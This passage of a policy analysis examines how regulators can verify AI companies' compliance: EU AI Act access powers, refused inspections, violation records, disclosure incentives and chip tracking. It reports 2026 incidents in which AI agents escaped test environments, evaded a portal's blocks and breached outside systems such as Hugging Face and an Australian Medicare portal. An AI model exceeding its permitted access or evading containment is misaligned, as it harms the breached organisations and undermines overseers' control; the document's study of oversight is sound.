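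| Fines (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

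A company can be fined separately for failing to answer an information request or give access, and the maximum is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for either. If the maximum for obstruction were much lower, a company with a serious breach could pay the smaller fine to keep the breach hidden. Even with equal maximums, it might prefer the fine for obstruction if the evidence would lead the Commission to take its best model off the market.

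None of these provisions lets the Commission treat withheld information as proof of a hidden breach. The nearest thing to a presumption concerns confidentiality rather than compliance. If a company claims that a document contains business secrets but does not identify them and justify the claim when asked, the Commission may treat the document as containing none.

Refusal could also limit what the Commission can do next. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider that blocks the evaluation may prevent the Commission from establishing that concern. The article does not set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission might use that power instead, but it would have to show that doing so was necessary and appropriate.

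Providers have some protection against a mistaken accusation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The rules also bind outside evaluators to confidentiality, so a compliant provider has less reason to keep them out. Managed access similarly gives a compliant state less reason to refuse inspectors.

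It is disputed whether these powers cover a model that a company has never released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

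According to Regnier, an unreleased model can fall under the Commission's authority if it escapes control. A company that secretly trained a model and kept it under control might have a serious legal argument for not answering questions about it. Its refusal could then reflect its lawyers' reading of the Act as much as a wish to hide a violation.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in the last week of August but did not name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).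 On 1 September the Commission said that more than 30 firms had received requests (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*).

One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the second set went to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission used this silence to decide whom to question, without concluding that the companies had broken copyright law.

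Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 obliges model providers to answer such requests. But the Act also covers AI systems, the products that companies build on models, and according to Mondaq, a company can lawfully ignore a simple request about certain AI systems, although the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. A report that a company "ignored a simple request from Brussels" therefore shows non-compliance only if the company was obliged to answer that request.

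No major provider seems to have refused to answer the Commission's questions. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had answered the August questions about safety, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission still sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about that year's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which models had caused them, which had occurred in Europe and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

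Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An incomplete report might come from a company that is hiding an incident or from one that hasn't noticed it. The Commission can fine a company for a negligently incomplete answer in either case, so a fine would not show whether the company had hidden the incident or missed it.

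In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Even complete answers may be false. An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is already building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the AI Office has only about 125 staff, and critics quoted by The New Indian Express doubt that this is enough. With so few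 people to check answers, a company that hides a training run might attract less attention by sending a complete but false answer than by refusing to reply.

### Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development and use of advanced AI in Europe.

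Meta was rejecting only one way of demonstrating compliance with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists duties the Act places on providers, such as keeping technical documentation and giving it to the AI Office on request. Meta would have had to meet these duties whether or not it signed. The Commission said at the time that non-signatories would have to demonstrate compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny, including more requests for information and access.

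It is reasonable for the AI Office to ask more questions of a company that doesn't follow the code, because it knows less about that company. A company that follows the code has already told the Office, in a standard form, how it intends to comply.

Meta's refusal stood out because so many of its competitors signed. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed by July 2026. Elon Musk's AI company had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta still had not signed.

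Meta's refusal to sign the code is some evidence of how willing it is to accept commitments beyond the law, but it is a poor indicator of covert development. A company planning to hide a model from the Commission might well sign, because refusing to sign or objecting to the code in public attracts scrutiny. Meta's sharp fall in the transparency index may not be a separate warning sign, since the fall and the refusal may both have come from a single decision to disclose less.

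Signing the code could become more informative if the Commission used its powers more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that early enforcement will determine whether providers take the code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. If signatories had to prove they were following it, a company with something to hide would find signing much less attractive.

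### When a government blocks a check on a company

Sometimes a company would accept a check but its government will not allow it. American export officials visit foreign companies to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. The officials often need the host government's help with these visits, called end-use checks, and in China the Ministry of Commerce arranges them.

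In October 2022 BIS announced a two-stage policy for cases where a host government prevents these checks. If the government has prevented a check for 60 days after the American request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for sales to the company and must obtain a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence for the goods specified in the listing, which BIS often refuses.

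BIS changed its regulations in the same month to make clear that a host government's sustained lack of cooperation could justify an Entity List designation. The 60-day periods come from a policy memorandum, which officials can change more easily than a regulation.

The Unverified List is a form of closer scrutiny. It means BIS could not confirm that a company was a legitimate and reliable recipient, much as the IAEA could report that it was unable to verify North Korea's declaration. The Entity List normally requires facts that give reason to believe a company is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. When BIS adds a company to the Entity List because a check remains blocked, it comes closer to presuming something against the company, though it presumes only a risk.

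Shares in WuXi Biologics, a Chinese manufacturer of medicines, fell by more than a fifth in a day when BIS put two of its subsidiaries on the Unverified List in February 2022. American officials later completed their checks, and BIS removed both subsidiaries before the end of the year. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List after Russia had continued to prevent checks.

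A company in this position has very little control over the evidence that would clear it, so a court would have a weak basis for an adverse inference. BIS still has practical reasons to restrict exports, since it cannot know where the goods have gone and the cost to the company may persuade its government to cooperate. But the listing then reflects the government's conduct, and an analyst who treated it as a sign of the company's dishonesty would be blaming the company for a decision it may have opposed.

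The New Indian Express reports that it took months for the EU to test Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, following US export-control orders. An unnamed EU official conceded that this could happen again. An observer who knew only that the EU had lacked access might have blamed Anthropic.

### Drugs from plants that refuse inspection

Under American drug law, a regulator can act on a refused inspection without guessing what the firm may be hiding. Since 2012, a drug has counted as "adulterated" if its manufacturer delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling adulterated drugs is illegal, and the FDA can stop them at the border. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

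The FDA does not have to show that the pills contain anything harmful. The law already called drugs "adulterated" if they were made without adequate manufacturing controls, even if a particular batch was good. Patients cannot check how a factory operates, so a drug from an uninspected plant lacks an assurance they need, regardless of its contents. The agency's guidance allows for reasonable explanations, so a plant does not automatically lose its market because an inspection has to be moved to another week.

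The rule also works across borders. American inspectors cannot force their way into a factory in India or China, but the factory's owner knows that refusing them could lose American customers. Owners who want those customers have a strong reason to prepare for inspections, so refusals without a good explanation become unusual. Such a refusal may then be fairly strong evidence of a problem, but the FDA can exclude the factory's drugs without having to infer one.

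A similar rule for AI could keep a model off the market until its developer admitted evaluators. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could have much the same effect. Covert development is harder to deter this way, because a company that uses a secret model only for its own research has no sales to lose. A regulator would need to withhold something the company wanted during training, such as advanced chips. End-use checks are meant to do this, but they depend on the host government's cooperation.

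### Promises to admit evaluators

In September 2026 the chief executives of leading AI companies made promises that could make a later refusal of access more significant. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

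Later that month, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) describes the companies' commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Breaking even a voluntary promise can be evidence of a violation. Suppose that, without any pledge, 60% of compliant companies and 90% of violators would refuse an outside evaluator. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a refusal would raise an estimated 5% chance of a violation to about 7%. If public pledges made refusal embarrassing enough to reduce those rates to 15% and 60%, the ratio would be 4, and a refusal would raise the same 5% estimate to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a promise with no legal force could make a refusal stronger evidence, provided that it persuades many compliant companies to accept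 evaluators.

It would do so only if outsiders could recognise a refusal. A company might welcome evaluators but exclude them from models it does not plan to release, or let them see test results without choosing the tests. If the pledge did not cover these points, the company could say it had kept its word. OpenAI would also have an obvious reason to withdraw, unrelated to concealment, if Anthropic did, because Altman's promise was to match Anthropic's.

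Promising to admit evaluators is much weaker evidence of good conduct than admitting them. A company with a secret project can make the promise at almost no risk, particularly if it expects to negotiate the terms for months. The risk becomes serious only when the evaluators arrive and ask to see the training records.

A regulator could make some of these promises binding. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can do this when the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has long treated some broken privacy promises as deception of consumers, but it is unclear whether a broken promise to admit AI evaluators would qualify. If a company made a binding commitment to admit evaluators and then shut them out, the regulator could penalise the breach without knowing what the company's training records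 contained.

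## Past violations: what a record predicts and how records mislead

If a firm breaks a binding commitment by shutting out evaluators, outsiders will probably hold the violation against it in the next dispute. They have some reason to, since firms that have broken rules are more likely than others to break them again. But a firm's record contains only the violations that somebody discovered, so it depends partly on how hard people looked and how much the firm told them.

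### Why violations repeat

Suppose an AI company secretly exceeded a limit on training last year because it was falling behind its competitors. If it is still behind, it has the same motive this year. It also has employees who know how to run a hidden project and have shown they are willing to.

Some firms break rules repeatedly without anyone planning to, because their internal controls are weak. Internal controls are the procedures managers use to find out what employees are doing and keep it within the rules. The same weakness may lead a firm to pollute a river, underpay its staff and publish inaccurate accounts.

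*Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* examines whether one kind of violation predicts another. It uses data on 6,297 companies from 2000 to 2019 to test whether those that US regulators had penalised over matters such as pollution, safety or wages were more likely to correct their published accounts later. To make the comparison fairer, it matches each year in which a company received a penalty with penalty-free years at companies in the same industry with similar profits, debt and age.

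After a penalty, a company was 7.5 percentage points more likely to correct its accounts in some later year, compared with an average of 22%. An increase from 22% to 29.5% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so a penalty is modest evidence of trouble elsewhere in the company. Without matching, the paper's correlations imply a gap of only about 2 points. Penalised companies tend to be older, and older companies correct their accounts less often, so comparing raw records would miss much of the association. The corrections include honest errors, which are at least as consistent with weak controls as with dishonesty.

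The paper also cites research by Raghunandan and Ruchti on companies that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had penalised in one state. These companies later had fewer violations in that state but more in others, as one would expect if their motives had not changed.

It is hard to measure how often firms repeat exactly the same violation. In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues took 23,499 OSHA inspections of American factories between 1992 and 2002 that had found serious violations of any of 91 common safety and health rules, and checked every later inspection of the same factories for ten years. For the median rule, only 4.0% of later inspections found the same violation.

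But many of those inspections were narrow visits prompted by a complaint, or visits by a safety specialist who was unlikely to notice a breach of a health rule. When the researchers counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, which were best able to catch violations, the median rose to 7.6%. This made the same factories look almost twice as likely to reoffend. For the general rule that dangerous machines must have guards, the figure was 36%, perhaps partly because a missing guard is easy to see.

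A few firms usually account for many of the violations. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,975 inspections of 567 Dutch chemical companies over 15 years. Violations were common, but a small minority of chronic violators committed a disproportionate share. Characteristics such as size and sector were only weakly related to violation patterns, so an observer could not easily have identified the chronic violators without their records.

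However, having a record may mean very little. Kluin and colleagues recount a study by the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, who examined sanctions against 70 of the largest American corporations over about 45 years and found that 68 were repeat offenders. Among firms like these, an observer would learn more from the number and type of violations than from the fact that a firm had some.

### Which past violations are relevant

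A conviction for smuggling AI chips is stronger evidence of covert AI development than a privacy fine, though both are past violations. Suppose 30% of firms with a covert project and 25% of compliant firms have been fined over privacy. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a fine raises an estimated 5% chance of a covert project to about 6%. Now suppose 10% of firms with a covert project and 0.5% of compliant firms have been convicted of smuggling chips. The ratio is 20, so a conviction raises the same 5% estimate to about 51%.

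These percentages are invented, but the difference is plausible. Large technology firms handle a lot of personal data and often break privacy rules. A firm that smuggles chips has shown that it wants restricted hardware, can get it and is willing to hide its activities. A clean record is much less informative. In this example, 90% of firms with a covert project have never smuggled chips, so a record free of smuggling lowers the estimate only from 5% to about 4.5%.

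Researchers have limited evidence on how well one kind of corporate offence predicts another. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that followed firms over time and found that most examined only one or two types of offence. They argue that a firm that keeps breaking one rule may lack the expertise to follow it, whereas a firm that breaks many different rules is more likely to have a problem with its culture or structure. Among Dutch chemical companies, earlier incidents helped predict later incidents, but earlier rule violations did not.

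Intent also affects what a violation predicts. If a laboratory underreported the size of a training run because an engineer used the wrong formula, it may well make other mistakes. If its managers altered the figure, they have shown they are willing to deceive an overseer, which is much more relevant to covert development. The entry in a public register could look the same in both cases.

Old violations are usually weaker evidence than recent ones, but not always. Meester, Kluin and colleagues' *Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping* found that the companies responsible for a disproportionate share of violations kept changing, and it advises regulators to regularly reassess which companies to target. However, Mendeloff and colleagues found that factories' rates of repeating a violation stayed fairly stable over ten years, after rising at first. A factory may keep the same machines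 and habits for a decade, but an AI company could replace most of its hardware and staff in a few years, so its old violations probably lose relevance faster.

New leaders can make an old record less relevant, but the people responsible may take their habits elsewhere. Egan, Matvos and Seru used nearly eight million yearly observations of American financial advisers in *Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. An adviser with past misconduct was 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct in a given year than one without. The gap was still 1.9 points among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, so most of the extra risk came from the adviser and not the workplace. If an AI company dismisses the managers who hid a project and a competitor hires them, an observer should become somewhat less suspicious of the first company and more suspicious of the second.

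Firms often say they have fixed whatever caused a violation. American prosecutors sometimes forgo a conviction and accept a settlement that requires the company to change how it operates. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of these settlements, finds that companies that settled later committed fewer crimes and less accounting misconduct, but had more regulatory violations than companies that pleaded guilty. A promise of reform is therefore a weak reason to disregard a record. It would be more convincing if outsiders tested the new controls and found that they worked.

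### How inspections create a record

Two hypothetical firms each commit 10 violations a year. Inspectors visit the first firm three times as often as the second, and find 60% of the first firm's violations and 20% of the second's. The first firm's record therefore shows 6 violations and the second's shows 2, although the firms behave identically.

The next year, the regulator divides the same number of visits in proportion to the records. The first firm has 6 of the 8 recorded violations, so it again receives three quarters of the visits, and inspectors again find 6 violations there and 2 at the other firm. After ten years the totals are 60 and 20. The regulator now appears to have a decade of consistent evidence that the first firm is three times as bad.

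A regulator that knew what share of violations its inspectors caught at each firm could correct the error by dividing the number found by that share, since 6 / 0.6 and 2 / 0.2 are both 10. Regulators usually don't know that share. They could instead compare the number of violations found per visit, which would be the same for both firms here, but that works only if the visits are equally thorough.

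Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a more general result about software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In their basic model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of recorded crime, and any crime the officer finds there adds to its record.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer ought to divide visits equally in the long run. Instead, the first area's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of crimes recorded in the two areas at the start. For the two invented firms, the distribution would be Beta(6, 2). The first firm would then receive 75% of all future visits on average, and would have a 94% chance of permanently receiving more than half.

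Small real differences make the outcome more extreme. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends them only to the second area. The record will come to suggest that all the crime happens there, even though that area has only slightly more.

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the feedback between patrols and crime records but do not remove it. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first should receive about 48% of visits. The paper's formula gives it 38% when residents' reports carry a tenth of the weight in the record, and 46% when they carry half.

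For AI companies, similar reports could come from hacked organisations, employees or journalists. But these sources may pay more attention to famous companies, whereas residents in the model report crime at the true rate in both areas.

The same feedback could affect how the European Commission oversees AI companies. Sending further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November was a sensible use of its small staff. But the answers may add to those two companies' records, while the record of a competitor it didn't question stays short. A regulator can reduce this problem by checking some companies at random, regardless of their records.

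If AI regulators concentrated entirely on companies with bad records, they could also lose an efficient way to deter violations by other companies. Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied enforcement of the US Clean Water Act and found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. The main reason was that regulators seldom have to carry out a threat against a firm that seldom breaks the rules, so maintaining the threat takes few resources.

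### How the 2026 incidents became known

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by searching websites and running code. The incidents became public in different ways.

| Company | Incident | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
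| OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI found it in a later review and told the Australian government on 10 September |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations during tests that dated back to April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| Google | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May | Press reports |

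The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's reporting. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covered Anthropic's disclosure. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, calls the Google incident the first known case of an AI escaping a controlled test and entering real systems. Some of Anthropic's tests began earlier, so the order of companies on a list of incidents may reflect when somebody checked for them.

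Meta's delay of a model over safety concerns does not belong on this list, because postponing a release is not a violation.

The Australian case has the most detailed public timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of messages in November after a senator asked for them. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time, when it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme, on 10 September.

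The government therefore heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. The first 54 days mostly show how poorly OpenAI was monitoring its agents, unless the company knew about the breach before documenting it. The last 29 days are more relevant to its candour. OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained that the company had written to a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. Staff at Services Australia did not see the email until the next afternoon.

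The government caused some of the later delay. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September. The messages also show that an official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. If OpenAI had stayed silent for that reason, an outsider could easily have thought it was hiding the incident from the government.

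### Poor containment and deliberate hiding

The Medicare breach was a failure of containment, which means keeping an AI agent within the systems it has permission to use. OpenAI said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company found the breach by looking for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack. An agent had evaded the portal's blocks, but this does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to conceal the breach.

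Evidence of deliberate hiding would include managers denying a breach they knew about, destroying the relevant logs or telling employees not to report it. A long delay in reporting could be a sign of any of these, but it could also come from lawyers checking a draft or engineers working through thousands of other cases.

Poor containment still matters, because a company that cannot track what its agents do may also struggle to track how much computation it uses, and could exceed a training limit by accident. The Medicare breach is good evidence of weak controls but poor evidence of a covert project. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. It also quotes Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, as saying that incident reports should be timely, complete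 and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not.

### When disclosure makes a record worse

If outsiders treat every disclosed incident as a sign of bad character, they give laboratories a reason to stay silent. For example, suppose two hypothetical laboratories have five incidents each. One searches its logs carefully and discloses four, while the other barely searches and discloses one. Outsiders who count only disclosed incidents would judge the more open laboratory to be four times as bad.

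Penalties can have the same effect. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident that a company keeps secret, and any incident that becomes public does the company 50 units of harm through fines and lost business. The company then loses 50 units for certain if it discloses an incident but only 10 on average if it stays silent, so it does better by saying nothing.

Disclosure should reduce a company's responsibility for an incident without erasing it. A company that lost nothing from reported accidents would have less reason to prevent them, and Services Australia still had to take its portal offline and investigate the breach even though OpenAI had reported it. In the example, suppose the penalty is 15 units for an incident that the company reports and 100 for one that it hides. The company would lose 15 units by reporting and an average of 20 by staying silent, so it should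 report. The 15-unit penalty would also still give it a reason to prevent the next incident.

This works only if the penalty for a reported incident stays below 20 units. If the public thinks 15 is too lenient, the regulator can raise the penalty for hidden incidents, or get better at finding them, and then raise the penalty for reported ones.

Rewarding companies for reporting their own violations is hardest to get right when they already have a record. In *Trumping Recidivism*, Oded (2018) examined an American policy that rewarded companies for reporting their own bribery, cooperating with investigators and fixing the problem. The policy excluded repeat offenders, which Oded considers its major shortcoming. A company with one past violation would have had less reason to report a second, even though prosecutors might particularly want to hear about it. A similar AI policy that excluded companies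 with past incidents would have ruled out OpenAI by September. But a company that received the full penalty discount every time could treat the reduced penalty as a routine expense, so giving repeat offenders a smaller discount may be better than giving them none.

A company's voluntary report of an incident is some evidence that its controls are weak, but it is little evidence that the company hides things, and may even be evidence that it doesn't. Observers should give only limited credit for such reports, because a company could report small incidents to look honest while concealing a large one.

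### Does China always break its agreements?

People often apply the same reasoning to states. MIRI's governance team, which drafted the proposed ban on developing superintelligence, says a common objection is that China always breaks its word on international agreements, so it would sign the ban and start a secret project.

China has complied with some international rulings against it and rejected others. After it lost a World Trade Organization case over its rare-earth exports in 2014, it abolished the export quotas the following year. But it rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, made by a tribunal under a treaty that China had ratified. China is not unusual in rejecting a ruling. The United States refused to accept a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice about its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Since both countries have rejected rulings, such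 rejections are weak evidence about which of them would cheat on an AI agreement.

Some apparent violations by states begin with their firms. Between 2014 and 2017, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected rising emissions from eastern China of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that countries had agreed to stop producing. Other countries therefore did not have to rely on China's own reports to discover the problem. Investigators found Chinese foam manufacturers using the gas. The authorities cracked down, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. The government had failed to stop the firms for several years, but this does not show that it had planned the violation.

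Secret military programmes that violated arms treaties are a closer comparison with covert AI development. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban, which had no inspection system. The US State Department has repeatedly said it cannot establish whether China eliminated an earlier biological weapons programme, while China says it never had one. That unresolved suspicion is a reason for caution, but counting it as a confirmed violation would mean using past suspicion as evidence for new suspicion.

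MIRI answers the objection by arguing that, whatever China's record, states should check each other's chips and research and threaten consequences severe enough to deter cheating. Such an agreement could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. It would also apply to the United States, whose promises Chinese officials may trust no more than Americans trust China's.

This is a good reply to the claim that an agreement would be pointless without trust, but trust still matters. The MIRI author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, even 10,000 working together could reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. MIRI thinks the unmonitored chips would probably be too few to be a major concern, and that their number would fall as chips wore out, but says this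 is hard to predict. MIRI also has no settled definition of the research the agreement would forbid.

Governments would therefore still have to judge whether a rival was likely to gather hidden chips and use them. A relevant record of past violations could help, but Iraq's case shows the danger of relying on one too heavily. Iraq had cheated in earlier years, and that history helped mislead analysts about what weapons it had in 2003.

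### Whose record is chip smuggling?

Chip smuggling is probably the most relevant existing kind of record, but observers often attribute it to the wrong party. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case after unlawfully exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The month before, prosecutors in Florida had charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China without licences.

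An American company and its owner committed the violations in the Texas case. A Chinese firm that knowingly bought smuggled chips would also have a fairly relevant record, but one that bought them from an apparently legitimate reseller might not know they were smuggled. Neither case by itself shows what the Chinese government knew or did.

The Chinese government also never agreed to enforce American export controls, and it objects to them. A Chinese official who ignored the smuggling would therefore not be breaking a promise to the United States. The rules can also change quickly. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.

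Epoch AI estimates that at least 290,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, which suggests that a Chinese project could obtain a lot of hardware missing from official export records. A monitor should take this hardware into account when estimating how large a hidden project could be, whoever smuggled it.

The Chinese government's conduct would become much more informative if it signed an agreement requiring it to declare these chips. Suppose another member then gave China evidence of a smuggling network. If the authorities seized and declared the chips, the episode would count against the smugglers and be some evidence of the government's good faith. If officials instead warned the smugglers and moved the chips to an undeclared site, the violation would count against the government too.

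## Physical and human evidence that can test a suspicion

A government that thinks a rival has moved smuggled chips to a secret site needs to look for evidence that could prove it wrong. This requires a specific claim, such as "Since January, at least 10,000 H100-equivalents have been running at an undeclared site in the north of the country." Almost anything the rival does will fit a vague claim like "They are hiding something."

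Analysts can check this claim. If it is true, somebody must have obtained the chips, the site must draw about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and get rid of the resulting heat, and engineers must keep it running. If analysts look properly for these signs and find none, the claim becomes less likely.

The cluster size specified in the claim should be based on the rule that the rival may be breaking. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's proposed agreement in about three days, and one a tenth of that size could reach it in about a month. A search that could find only the larger cluster would therefore not show that the rival had kept to the limit.

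### Following the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner. The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a single powerful chip can count as two or more. Nobody has counted the chips one by one. Epoch estimates total sales mainly from chip makers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

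Most of the capacity is easy to assign because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that are grouped together in the data. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Most of these owners are probably not hiding anything, since analysts may never have noticed a small cloud company.

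Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish who uses it. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have very little hardware. The ownership data do not include the chips' locations. They also leave smuggled chips out of China's total, so those chips probably still count as the property of whoever first bought them.

Comparing a company's chip imports with its installed hardware can show whether any chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI describes press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, might have gone to China, but might also have been in storage or on their way to a new data centre. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

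Purchase records could also help with disputes about a firm's hardware. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has said it did not train its models on illegally imported chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China's AI Ambitions* describes this as impossible to verify because DeepSeek has not released its training code. But the code would not settle the question, since the same program can run on legally and illegally imported chips. Invoices and chip identifiers would be better evidence, if outsiders could confirm they were genuine and complete.

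New chips are easier to follow than old ones. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors at these companies and their customers could check the parts made against the chips that reach declared data centres. Factories discard defective chips, which would explain some of the difference, so inspectors would need to see those too. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if all new chips were under control, monitors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

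### What satellites and electricity meters can distinguish

A data centre's cooling equipment is its most distinctive feature from above. 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but they give off around 10 MW of heat, which requires large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. A row of towers beside a small building is unusual. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

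Smaller data centres look much more ordinary. The table uses the descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU*, with times calculated at the same operating rate as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is common |
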